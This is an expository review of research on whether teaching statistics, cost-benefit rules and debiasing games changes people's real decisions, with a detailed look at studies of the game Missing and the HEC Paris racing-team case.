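# Does Training in Explicit Normative Reasoning Improve Real Decisions?

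## What training in reasoning means and how its effects are measured

Universities, companies and intelligence agencies teach people explicit rules for combining probabilities, comparing options by cost and benefit, checking conclusions for known errors and building moral arguments. The teaching rests on the assumption that people who learn these rules will use them when something is at stake. Psychologists have disputed that assumption for more than a century, and AI companies now face a similar question when they train language models on written principles of good reasoning.

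A student might define the sunk cost fallacy correctly in an economics exam and still commit it the next day. The fallacy is continuing with something because of money already spent. For example, the student might drive an hour through snow to a dull basketball game, with the home team's star out injured, because the tickets were expensive. The ticket money is gone either way, so the student should consider only whether the game is worth the drive. Richard Nisbett's *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* poses a similar problem. Even long experience doesn't guarantee that people apply what they know. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman recalls that he and his collaborator Amos Tversky had taught and used statistics for years, but still put too much faith in small samples when they planned their own research.

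### Normative models and three ways to improve a decision

Calling Friday's drive an error requires a standard. Researchers use normative models as standards for judging what people actually do. A normative model is a rule of correct reasoning or choice, such as probability theory. Baron (2012) argues in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* that the field aims to improve judgments and decisions, and so needs criteria for good ones. In *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) define a bias as a deviation from this kind of objective standard.

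Some standards concern whether a person's choices are consistent with each other. Someone who prefers $25 in 51 weeks to $20 in 50 weeks, but prefers $20 today to $25 next week, has reversed a preference only because the dates moved closer. Other standards, such as calibration, concern whether judgments match the facts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain.

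Bayes's rule is an exact normative standard for changing one's mind. The new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is when the claim is true as when it is false. Soll and colleagues apply the rule to a relative's start-up. If one such venture in ten succeeds (odds of 1 to 9), and an inspiring founder's story is three times as common among the successes as among the failures, the new odds are 3 to 9, a 25% chance of success. An investor who considers only the story will probably guess much higher.

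Debiasing training is teaching meant to make people less prone to a known error. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compares it with two other remedies, the first of which is to change incentives. When school cafeterias halved the price of fresh fruit, sales rose fourfold. But when Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for late collection, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as something they could buy. Money also does little for people who lack the right method. Soll and colleagues describe an experiment in which people paid for accuracy were more likely to tinker with a reliable formula, and did worse than unpaid participants.

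The other remedy is to change how choices are presented. Raising a car's efficiency from 16 to 20 miles per gallon saves more fuel than raising it from 34 to 50 (1.25 gallons per 100 miles, compared with 0.94), even though the second gain looks bigger. Consumers see this more easily when the label gives gallons per 100 miles. Defaults work on the same principle. Automatic enrolment in a company's retirement plan can raise participation by as much as 37 percentage points.

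Neither remedy makes anyone a better reasoner in general. A label in gallons, for example, helps only with decisions about cars. Training is supposed to help people with decisions that no employer or government has arranged in advance. That is its main attraction and the hardest thing to demonstrate about it.

### From a lesson to a better result

According to Soll and colleagues, people can correct their own biases only if they have the right principle, recognize the situations that call for it, and are motivated to use it. The process from training to a better outcome can be divided a little more finely into five steps: a person learns the rule, notices that it applies, applies it correctly, acts on the answer, and gets a better result than the alternative would have produced.

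People can fail to learn a rule at all. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, use the term "error of comprehension" for cases where people do not recognise that the rule they broke is valid. Their example is a logic puzzle in which people see four cards marked A, T, 4 and 7 and choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose A and 4. Confronting people with the inconsistencies in their answers hardly improved their later performance.

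In an "error of application", by contrast, people know and accept a rule but do not use it, often because they fail to notice that it applies. Kahneman and Tversky report that one of them asked squash players whether the better player should prefer a game to 9 points or to 15. Most said that it made no difference, although all of them knew some statistics. When told that flukes are rarer in large samples, nearly all agreed at once that they had been wrong. They knew about sample size but had not thought of a squash match as a sample. The longer game does favor the better player. If every rally scores a point and the better player wins 55% of rallies, that player wins about 66% of games to 9 and about 71% of games to 15.

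In a more troubling case from the same paper, Kahneman and Tversky described a fictional woman, Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second description cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Among undergraduates without statistical training, 86% chose it, compared with 50% of psychology graduate students. When the researchers placed the two statements in a list of eight, over 80% of both groups made the error. Yet 83% of the graduate students endorsed the correct argument when they saw it written out. Training therefore helped when the problem was transparent, but not when six more statements hid its structure.

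A person may see that a rule applies and then misapply it. A student who has learned to ignore sunk costs might abandon a degree one term before the end, forgetting that the degree is worth the remaining term of tuition and work. Someone who knows the direction of a bias but not its size has to guess at the correction and can overshoot.

The knowing-doing gap is the difference between stating the right answer and acting on it. Soll and colleagues mention the person who repeatedly plans to eat healthily but gives in to snacks. More instruction in nutrition is unlikely to help this person much. Similarly, the student in the snow may have been able to define a sunk cost and still decided to drive.

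A correct decision can end badly, as when a patient dies in the operation that offered the best chance of survival. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of a decision's quality, and researchers who want to measure consequences need many decisions or many people. Following a rule of reasoning faithfully brings no benefit if the rule serves a goal that the person does not have.

A course can teach its material well and still improve few results, because the losses at each step compound. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, given success at the previous one, only about a third of the occasions for using the rule would end in a better result (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

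### Four outcome levels

Studies of training differ greatly in how far along this route they measure. It helps to sort their evidence into four outcome levels.

| Level | What researchers measure | Example, after a lesson on sunk costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The kind of task that the lesson taught | The student solves another problem about tickets |
| 2 | A new kind of problem | The student judges whether a university should replace an old hospital, and disregards past spending on it |
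| 3 | A decision that nobody presents as a test of the training | Some weeks later, the student walks out of a bad film |
| 4 | The consequences of decisions | Over several years, the student has more money or better grades than without the lesson |

Level 3 matters because a test can hint at which rule to use. Students who have just had a lesson on sunk costs don't have to recognize for themselves that a question about wasted tickets calls for the same rule. Sellier and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by scoring people's solutions to a business case without telling them that it measured the effect of an earlier debiasing game. Level 4 is even harder to measure. Nisbett reports that professors who regularly use cost-benefit rules earn higher salaries, but nobody had assigned those professors to learn the rules, and whatever led them to do so may also have raised their pay.

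Psychologists define transfer as applying what someone learned to a problem that differs from the training. Transfer is near if the new problem is similar, and far if the subject, format and setting all differ. Far transfer often fails even in experts. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Morewedge and colleagues note that physicians, like untrained patients, reverse their preference between equivalent treatments when the description changes from survival rates to death rates.

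*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) screened 52 articles and kept 12 that measured either bias at least two weeks after training or real behaviour outside the training context. Only one of the 12, by Sellier and colleagues, measured real behaviour outside training. The review concluded that there was insufficient evidence that such training substantially helps people in real life. Its search covered only studies explicitly about cognitive biases, not work on reasoning more broadly.

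### Why a higher score can mislead

If a company tests forty managers before and after a reasoning course and finds fewer biased answers the second time, the course may still have had no effect.

People get better at tests by taking them. Korteling and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, they too gave less biased answers than they had just after watching it.

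Another possibility is regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Nisbett gives the example of a traveller who returns to restaurants where she had a superb first meal and is usually disappointed. More restaurants can produce an excellent meal sometimes than every time, so a superb first meal probably came from a good restaurant that happened to do better than usual. Likewise, if the company chose managers who had just had an unusually bad quarter, most would have improved without any course.

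Dropouts can also produce a false gain. In Nisbett's example, 138 people joined a weight-loss club. The 81 who stayed for three months lost 9.7 pounds on average, but the people who quit may have been the ones who weren't losing weight. A reasoning course that tests only the students who finish has the same problem.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to training or to a comparison group. Practice, luck and the passage of time then affect both groups about equally, so the difference between the groups at the end estimates the effect of the training. People can still drop out, so careful researchers also report who left each group.

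Researchers usually express the difference as an effect size, written d:

d = (average of trained group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread within the groups. If untrained people average 50 on a 100-point scale of biased answers, trained people average 40, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.5 in size. If scores also follow a bell curve, the average trained person does better than about 69% of the untrained. (A similar measure, g, corrects for small samples.) Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies that use different scales, but the scales can still differ in importance. Training that produces a large d at level 1 may have no effect at level 3.

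The size of d also depends on which averages are compared. Morewedge and colleagues report a very large d of 1.68 for one debiasing game, but they compared players' scores before and after the game, so the figure includes any gain from practice on the test.

### The early dispute over whether reasoning can be taught

For most of Western history, educators took the power of general training for granted. Plato wanted future leaders to learn arithmetic because he thought it made the mind quicker at everything else, and English schoolmasters later made similar claims for Latin. Psychologists turned against the idea around 1900. Edward Thorndike wrote in 1906 that special training had much less general influence than people supposed. As late as 1980, the cognitive scientist Allen Newell held that problem-solving skills mostly apply only to the task on which people learned them.

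*Debiasing* (Fischhoff, 1982) reviews attempts to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. It compares these attempts to destructive testing, in which engineers push a design past its limits to learn why it holds. Trying to remove a bias similarly tests how robust it is, and a successful attempt offers a clue to its cause.

He distinguished four strategies, each more demanding than the last. For overconfidence, the first is to warn people that the bias exists. The second is to describe its direction as well, by telling them that their stated confidence will probably be too high. The third is to give each person feedback, which could show that only 70% of the answers they felt 90% sure of were right. The fourth is extended training with repeated feedback and coaching.

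*A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) found people almost uniformly overconfident in eight experiments, even after a warning that the tasks were difficult. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suspected that the few procedures that reduced overconfidence had worked by giving people hints about which way to move their confidence ratings, without giving them a better sense of what they knew. The weather forecasters are the best evidence for the fourth strategy, since they get training, prompt feedback and a reason to care, though their skill does not extend beyond forecasting the weather.

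Kahneman became the best-known pessimist. He and Tversky observed that some errors of reasoning stay attractive even to people who know they are errors. If so, knowledge alone will not remove them. But when the economist Tyler Cowen pressed him on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Kahneman conceded that people can talk themselves out of some biases, though he declined to generalise.

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett complained in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* that psychologists had rejected general training on "rather scant evidence". Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987) proposed in *Teaching reasoning* that even brief formal instruction may improve everyday reasoning. Nisbett's explanation is that people already have rough, intuitive versions of many statistical rules, so a teacher only has to refine them. His experiments with short lessons and university courses are the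 main support for this view.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that people can learn statistical rules. They differ on how often people will notice, unprompted, that a rule applies. The squash players' result fits both views, because Nisbett can point out that one sentence was enough to bring out the right answer, and Kahneman that the players needed it. Tests at levels 1 and 2 are poorly suited to settling this question.

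The psychologist Hal Arkes raised a separate worry in 1991. He compared mental shortcuts to the body's stress response, which helps people escape danger but causes disease when it is chronic. On this view, a bias is a side effect of a shortcut that usually works, and training that suppresses the shortcut could do more harm than the bias did. A shopper who calculated the expected value of every shirt might do very well on a test of decision rules but be worse off for making the calculations. A study would have to reach level 4 to detect this harm.

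## Courses in statistics and cost-benefit rules

### A batting average after twenty at-bats

The squash players in Kahneman and Tversky's anecdote had overlooked the law of large numbers. As a random sample grows, its average tends to move closer to the average of the population it comes from. The standard error measures the typical size of the remaining gap. For a proportion, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

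where p is the true proportion and n is the number of observations. Halving the error takes four times as many observations.

A baseball player who gets a hit in 30% of his at-bats over the long run has a batting average of .300. Over 20 at-bats, the standard error of his average is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20), or about .10. An early average of .450 means nine hits, only three more than expected, and a .300 hitter will do at least that well about 11% of the time by luck alone. Among forty such hitters, four or five should do so. Over 500 at-bats the standard error shrinks to about .02, and .450 would then be about seven standard errors above the player's long-run average. Chance is therefore enough to explain why the early leader's average falls, without a theory about pressure or complacency.

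The rule also applies outside sport. Suppose a high-school student has friends at two colleges. The friends at the first are happy and the friends at the second are not, but the student spends a day at each and gets the opposite impression. A day is a very small sample of college life, so the friends' reports should usually count for more. People find this harder to see than the baseball case because they rarely think of a visit as a sample.

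### Twenty-five minutes of training, and a telephone call

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, gave short lessons on the law of large numbers to 347 adults and high-school students from the New Jersey suburbs. They randomly assigned small groups to different lessons. Some participants read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in samples of 1, 4 and 25. Others read three everyday problems with worked answers, and a third group did both. Everyone then wrote answers to problems on topics such as slot machines, car repairs and choosing a college.

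People used some statistical idea in 42% of their answers without training, 56% after the urn lesson, 54% after the worked examples and 64% after both. Among the answers that used statistics, the share that used it correctly rose from 54% to 71% with the full lesson. People improved about as much on the college problem as on the slot machines, even though all the worked examples came from a middle category of sports, grades and repair records. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, the kind of problem used in the examples again made no difference.

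These are real gains on new kinds of problem (level 2). But trained participants read in the test instructions that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. The hint did not produce the gains on its own, since a group that got only a one-sentence definition and the same hint scored 44%, but it may still have been necessary. Training also made wrong objections to sample size slightly more common. On three problems where the sample was already large, or was biased but not small, about 16% of trained people made this mistake, compared with about 10% of untrained people.

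The best-known part of the work tested students without hinting that the questions were about statistics. Fong and colleagues randomly chose 193 men from an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan and telephoned half of them in the first week of the semester and half in the last. The caller said she was conducting a campus survey of opinions on sports, and began with opinion questions on topics such as recruiting violations. Nobody voiced any suspicion about the survey. She then asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. Of the men called at the start of the course, 16% mentioned chance variation, compared with 37% of those called at the end. On a question about why early-season batting averages of .450 never last, the share rose from 50% to 70%.

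The course had no effect on answers to two other questions. One was whether the better squash player should prefer a one-point or a five-point tie-breaker, which is nearly the question that Kahneman and Tversky's acquaintances got wrong. The researchers could not explain why the course didn't help with it. The study also had no comparison group of students who went without a statistics course over the same months, although ordinary campus life seems unlikely to have doubled the number of statistical answers about rookies.

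The survey falls just short of level 3. The men did not know that anyone was testing their training, but they were explaining someone else's performance and had no decision to make. After a full course, 63% of them still gave a non-statistical explanation for the rookies' performance.

In *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*, Fong and Nisbett (1991) tested how long such training lasts. They taught people the law of large numbers with examples from either sports or ability testing, then tested them on both subjects, either immediately or two weeks later. The subject of the examples made no difference on the immediate test. After two weeks, people did worse on the subject they had not studied than on the one they had, but still better than people with no training. They seemed to be relying on their memory of the rule rather than the details of the examples,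 which supports Nisbett's view that people can learn such rules in abstract form. Ploger and Wilson (1991) replied in *Statistical Reasoning* that the improvement was statistically significant, but that most students still did not apply the rule to the problems after training. Both descriptions are accurate, so the result might please a teacher but would not satisfy an employer who needs the rule applied every time.

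### What two years of graduate school teach

A longer education might improve reasoning more than a lesson with gumballs. Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students at Michigan when they arrived and again at the start of their third year. The test covered statistics and research method (for instance, whether a fall in crime shows that a police chief is competent when crime fell further in neighbouring cities). It also covered conditional reasoning (problems of the form "if p, then q").

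| Programme | Students tested twice | Statistics and method | Conditional reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | Improved | Improved |
| Medicine | 87 | Improved | Improved |
| Law | 77 | No reliable change | Improved |
| Chemistry | 18 | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The pattern matches what the programmes teach. Medical students learn about false positives and about habits that go together, such as smoking and drinking coffee. Law students practise reasoning about permissions and obligations. Early chemistry courses involve little of either. Familiarity with the test is unlikely to explain the pattern, because 129 other medical students who took it twice, about six weeks apart, did no better on these kinds of reasoning the second time.

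Legal training may help with conditionals because it gives people a familiar form for the rule. About 20% of people solve the original version of the four-card puzzle described earlier, but about 60% solve a version that says a person must meet a precondition before taking an action. For example, an airport health official checking that arriving passengers have had cholera vaccinations can easily see the need to turn over the forms marked "entering" and those that list only other vaccines. In earlier experiments that Lehman and colleagues describe, a whole course in formal logic did not improve performance on such puzzles, but brief instruction about obligations did, apparently because people already partly know the rules for obligations.

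In a replication at the University of California, Los Angeles, third-year students in the social branches of psychology averaged 64% on statistics and method, against 41% for first-years. In the natural-science branches, such as physiological psychology, third-years scored 36% and first-years 47%, a difference too small to be reliable in groups of eight and nine students. Lehman and colleagues note that both branches teach the rules formally, and suggest that the social branches give much more practice in applying them to everyday events. If they are right, teaching the abstract rule may not be enough, and practice matters at least as much.

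However, the students had chosen their own fields. People drawn to social psychology may learn this sort of reasoning more readily than people drawn to chemistry, even if both start with similar scores. ASCD's *Tools for Smarter Thinking*, written for teachers, lists statistics, microeconomics and philosophy among the courses that "definitely improve thinking skills", but evidence of this kind is too weak to support "definitely". The evidence also comes entirely from written tests, so it reaches only level 2.

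### Sunk costs and opportunity costs

Cost-benefit rules are for choosing what to do, whereas statistical rules are for judging what is true. The basic cost-benefit rule is to choose the option with the greatest net benefit, and two other rules follow from it. The sunk-cost rule is to ignore costs that can't be recovered, such as money already spent on basketball tickets. The opportunity-cost rule is to count the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out as a cost of that choice.

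Nisbett (2015), in *Do you think like an economist?*, imagines a diner who has waited hours for a disappointing plate of stroganoff and could leave, take a stroll and buy a good hot dog. Suppose finishing the stroganoff is worth $2 to the diner, and the stroll and hot dog are worth $6 after paying for the hot dog. Staying then leaves the diner $4 worse off than leaving, however long the wait was. Nisbett's test is to imagine not having waited and ask whether one would still eat the stroganoff. The same reasoning applies where no money is involved. Arkes and Blumer mention people who stay in a terrible job because they spent a year training for it.

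In one test of how often people break these rules, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020, *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*) had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to exchange it for a plainly better one. Only 23% kept the worse ticket, so in a case this clear there were few errors for training to remove. About a third of the effect came from people's general attachment to things they own.

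Opportunity costs are easier to miss, because nothing in a shop shows what else the money could buy. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues, in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, found that people became less willing to buy when reminded of the alternatives. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, put the effects in those experiments at d = 0.45 to 0.85, but their pooled estimate across many experiments was about 0.2. A reminder can only work on people who had not already thought of the alternatives, so the neglect looks like an error of application.

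Knowing the term "opportunity cost" does not ensure that people apply it correctly either. Pilkington's *Why Economists Fail to Make ‘Rational’ Judgments and Why You Should Too* discusses a survey that Paul Ferraro and Laura Taylor gave to professional economists. The economists had to imagine having a free ticket to an Eric Clapton concert on the same night as a Bob Dylan concert. A Dylan ticket cost $40, and they would have paid up to $50 to see him. They then chose the opportunity cost of seeing Clapton from four options. The textbook answer is $10, the net benefit they would give up by not seeing Dylan. Only about 22% chose it, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from guessing.

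Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, found that people trained in cost-benefit rules were more likely to use them. One of the two groups they studied had long formal training and consisted mainly of economics professors, whom they compared with professors in other fields. The economists' answers and reported behaviour followed the rules more closely. The questions covered choices such as abandoning something already paid for, or owning a microwave oven, which frees time for other things.

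That comparison has the same weakness as the graduate-school study, because people who already think in terms of costs and benefits may be more likely to become economists. The researchers avoided this problem with the second group by randomly assigning people without such training to a brief lesson or no lesson. The lesson affected both their reasoning and the behaviour they later reported. This randomised trial provides some evidence at level 3, which is more than the telephone survey offered. But the behaviour was self-reported, and someone who has just learned that it is intelligent to walk out of a bad film may be more likely to remember doing so, or more willing to admit it. Ruling this out would require observing the behaviour directly.

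### Do people who use the rules do better?

If most people don't follow cost-benefit rules, psychologists who call the rules normative need to explain why people should follow them. Larrick, Nisbett and Morgan (1993), in *Who Uses the Cost-Benefit Rules of Choice?*, reasoned that if the rules help people get what they want, those who use them should be doing better. At Michigan, they found that professors who used the rules had higher salaries, and students who used them had better grades than their test scores would predict.

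The grades, like the salaries, are only correlated with use of the rules. A well-organised person may get good grades and also drop hopeless projects early. Comparing students with similar test scores removes some differences in ability but none in diligence or family background. A high salary could also lead people to act as the rules recommend, which would make them look like good cost-benefit reasoners. A well-paid professor loses little by abandoning an expensive dinner, and an hour of that professor's time is worth more, so buying a machine that saves time makes more sense. Of the two studies, only the 1990 experiment used random assignment, and it did not measure outcomes at level 4 as the 1993 study did.

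### Trials of financial education

Personal finance courses teach a narrower set of rules, about interest, budgeting, saving and debt. Researchers have tested these courses on a far larger scale. Kaiser, Lusardi, Menkhoff and Urban (2022), in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors*, combined 76 randomised trials with more than 160,000 participants in all. On average, the courses raised scores on tests of financial knowledge by about 0.20 standard deviations and improved financial behaviour by about 0.10.

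If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took a course knew more than about 58% of those who did not, and behaved better than about 54% of them. Comparing the two effects can't tell us what share of the learning turned into action, because one is measured in standard deviations of quiz scores and the other in standard deviations of savings. Still, the drop is what one would expect if some people learn a rule but don't notice when it applies, or don't act on it.

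A trial needs roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10. That is several times the whole sample in any of the Michigan experiments, so they could have missed an effect on behaviour as large as the one that financial courses produce.

The financial trials are the strongest evidence here that teaching explicit rules changes what people do outside the classroom, and they reach level 3. But the transfer is fairly near, because a course on saving is meant to change saving. A change in behaviour also does not guarantee a better result. Someone who learns to save and puts $1,000 into an account paying 4%, while owing $1,000 on a credit card at 20%, is $160 a year worse off than if they had paid off the debt.

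## Games and videos that teach people about their biases

In *Missing*, a detective game for adults, players make a biased choice and then learn what was wrong with it. A course in statistics or personal finance usually works in the opposite order, stating a rule first and letting students practise it afterwards. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, paid for the game through its Sirius programme, which tested whether video games could reduce the biases common in intelligence analysis. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of American analysts before the Iraq War, who were so sure that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction that they often dismissed signs that it had none.

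### The search for Terry Hughes

*Missing* (Symborski, Barton and colleagues, 2014) describes a game that tempts players into three biases. The player is an amateur detective in New York whose neighbour, Terry Hughes, has disappeared. The opening suggests foul play, and the player searches Terry's apartment for clues. A player who looks only at clues that point to a crime, and overlooks others that matter, shows confirmation bias. The player also watches a clip of Terry fidgeting in a lift and has to say whether she is a nervous person. Saying yes may be a case of the fundamental attribution error, explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their situation. Later, players rate how biased they were and compare themselves with other players. Those who see bias in everyone else's play but not in their own have a bias blind spot.

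Each of the three episodes ends with a review. Experts define the biases, suggest ways to avoid them and describe professionals who committed them, such as the Iraq analysts. Players then learn how biased each of their own choices was and how they could have chosen better. Finally, they work through practice problems with immediate feedback. *The Design and Development of Serious Games Using Iterative Evaluation* (2017), by Symborski, Barton and colleagues, explains that play comes first because people who don't yet know what the game is for are more likely to make biased choices, and the lesson that follows is then about their own mistake. The game combines all four strategies that Fischhoff distinguished, from a simple warning to extended coaching.

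Three exercises are about confirmation bias. One is the four-card puzzle described earlier. In another, someone bakes a cake with margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients, and it turns out well. To test whether the honey was responsible, the player should bake it again with sugar but keep the margarine and brown flour. In the third, the player has to work out how to tell whether a stranger is an extravert, and the advice is to include questions that would reveal an introvert. In all three, the player learns to look for evidence that would show the idea being tested to be wrong.

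Symborski and colleagues report that the first version of the game lowered players' scores for confirmation bias by only 2%, compared with 55% for the fundamental attribution error and 45% for the bias blind spot. IARPA could drop a weak team after any round of testing, so the developers used the test scores and players' comments to revise the game over two more rounds.

### What players retained

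Morewedge and colleagues tested the revised game on 243 people in Pittsburgh. They randomly assigned each person either to play it, which took about an hour, or to watch a half-hour video that defined the same three biases, acted them out and suggested remedies. The video gave no practice or personal feedback. Everyone took a test of biased judgment before and immediately after the training, and those who could still be reached took one online eight weeks later. Players' bias scores were 46% lower immediately after the training and 35% lower after eight weeks. Viewers' scores were 19% lower immediately after and 20% lower after eight weeks.

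In a second experiment, 238 people played a sequel or watched a matching video about three other biases: anchoring (relying too heavily on the first number one sees), projection (assuming that other people think and feel as one does), and representativeness (judging probability by resemblance, as people did with Linda the bank teller). The follow-up was 12 weeks later. The table gives the fall in each bias as an effect size (d).

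| Bias | Game, immediately | Game, 8 or 12 weeks later | Video, immediately | Video, 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

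These are large effects for such short training, although the effect on confirmation bias nearly halved in eight weeks. Korteling and colleagues disregard the anchoring results because people's answers were too inconsistent across the anchoring questions to measure a single tendency.

The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise biases. In the first experiment, viewers' scores on a recognition test rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, and players' scores rose from 36 to 59. Yet the players later gave fewer biased answers than the viewers. Being able to name a bias evidently does little to prevent it, so lectures and posters that list biases may not help much.

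The experiment also tested confirmation bias in six formats, three of which the game had taught. After eight weeks, players had improved by 0.24 on the taught formats and 0.65 on the untaught ones, but the difference was not reliable once the researchers adjusted for starting scores. This is evidence of transfer to new problems (level 2), though only to other written questions. One task that the paper lists as untaught comes from the 1968 study that Sellier and colleagues later cite for the game's four-card puzzle, so the division between taught and untaught formats is not entirely clear.

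A more serious weakness is that neither experiment had an untrained group, so the effects include any gain from practice on the test. Rhodes, Kopecky and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Decision Making With Serious Games*, evaluated five such games independently. In one experiment, the games reduced bias more than practice alone did. In a second, the three best games were no better after 12 weeks than an ordinary video about the same biases. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, compared *Missing*'s sequel with a five-minute break. People who only watched someone else play improved more than people who just took the test twice, so practice does not explain all of the gains, but this test came immediately after the training.

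The developers had also revised the game based on scores from the kind of test they later used to evaluate it. Such revisions can raise scores by making the game better preparation for the test. Researchers could check for this by observing how players make a decision that looks nothing like the test and that players do not connect with the game.

### An unannounced case about a racing team

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, attempted this check at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered 318 graduate students free training in managerial decision-making, and all but two accepted. They signed up for sessions over a 20-day period and played *Missing* for 80 to 100 minutes. In one of their ordinary classes, a different teacher gave them a business case that was not on the syllabus. Some students had already played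 the game and others had not. Nobody told them the case and the game were connected until they had finished both.

Each student played the head of a car-racing team and decided whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing had a large, certain cost, while racing paid well unless the engine failed. The case is modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after taking off in unusually cold weather. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. If the failures were scattered between 12 and 24 degrees, the first graph alone would suggest that temperature doesn't matter. But if every race without a failure took place above 18 degrees, the two graphs together would show that the engine had failed in every colder race. The morning of the race in the case is so cold that failure is nearly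 certain, but a student who hopes to race can easily look only at the first graph.

After excluding 26 students who might have known the case, the researchers had 290. Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. The relative reduction is

(72.2 − 58.8) ÷ 72.2 ≈ 0.19, or 19%

The original abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* stated that trained students were 29% less likely to race, which does not follow from these percentages. The abstract on the journal's website now gives 19%. The corrected figure is also easy to misread. Korteling and colleagues describe it as the share of students who showed transfer, but the difference between the groups was 13 percentage points, or about one better decision for every seven or eight students trained. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly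 be from about 2 to 24 points. Creative Technologies, one of the companies that made the game, advertises a "19% improvement in real-world decision-making" on its sales page, *MISSING*, but most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

Students were trained or not according to their timetables rather than at random. Organised students may have signed up early, and 22 of the 108 untrained students had booked a session but never came. The trained group also scored higher on a three-question test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to check an answer that seems obvious (2.44 against 2.18). The game might have caused that difference, or more reflective students might have played sooner. Sellier and colleagues found that cognitive reflection did not predict the decision to race, and that the effect of training remained when they controlled for both cognitive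 reflection and grades. The effect also remained among students who had played within a few days before or after the case, who were probably more alike. In the narrowest comparison, 50% of the students trained in the day before the case chose to race, against 86% of those who played in the day after it. But judging from the figures, this comparison included only 14 untrained students.

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker than it looks. Among students who had played at most 11 days earlier, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. The researchers found no significant difference between these groups, but with 57 students in the long-delay group, the gap between their 63% and the untrained students' 72% is also too small to be reliable. The sessions ran for less than half of 43 days, so the long-delay students must have been in classes that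 got the case after everyone had had a chance to play. Nearly all the untrained students they were compared with must therefore have come from other classes, which may have differed in other ways.

Training also made students less confident in whatever they decided. Withdrawing was both the cautious choice and the right one, so a game that only made people timid could have produced the same result. When Sellier and colleagues controlled for confidence, the effect of training was barely significant (p = 0.047). A better test would have included another case in which the evidence favoured racing, because sound training should make people more willing to race in that case, while timidity would make them less willing.

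The students' written reasons do not establish how the training worked. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, 1.45 on average against 2.07, but not reliably more arguments against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, which determined the right answer. Sellier and colleagues conclude that the game reduced one-sided reasoning. But they acknowledge that students may have written their reasons after making up their minds, and students who had already decided to withdraw would naturally list fewer arguments for racing.

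The study reaches level 3, but the task was still very different from a real management decision. No money or jobs depended on the answer, and the students decided alone, without a sponsor or colleague urging them to race. The case also included the decisive graph, whereas a real manager would have had to realise that the races without failures mattered and then ask for the data. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and one of them, Morewedge, had helped to develop the game. The experiment is worth repeating with random assignment and independent researchers.

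### The average of 54 trials

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, collected 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. They pooled the results and found that debiasing lessons reduced biased answers by g = 0.26 compared with control groups (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 60% of the untrained students.

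This is far below the effects of 1 or more for *Missing*, but much of the gap arises because Morewedge and colleagues compared players before and after training. When the Paris researchers compared trained students with untrained ones on two written tests, the same game had effects of 0.50 on the bias blind spot and 0.63 on the fundamental attribution error, roughly half of the immediate effects in Pittsburgh. Its effect on the decision to race, converted to the same scale, was about 0.33. On this evidence, *Missing* may be somewhat better than the average lesson, but it is not far better.

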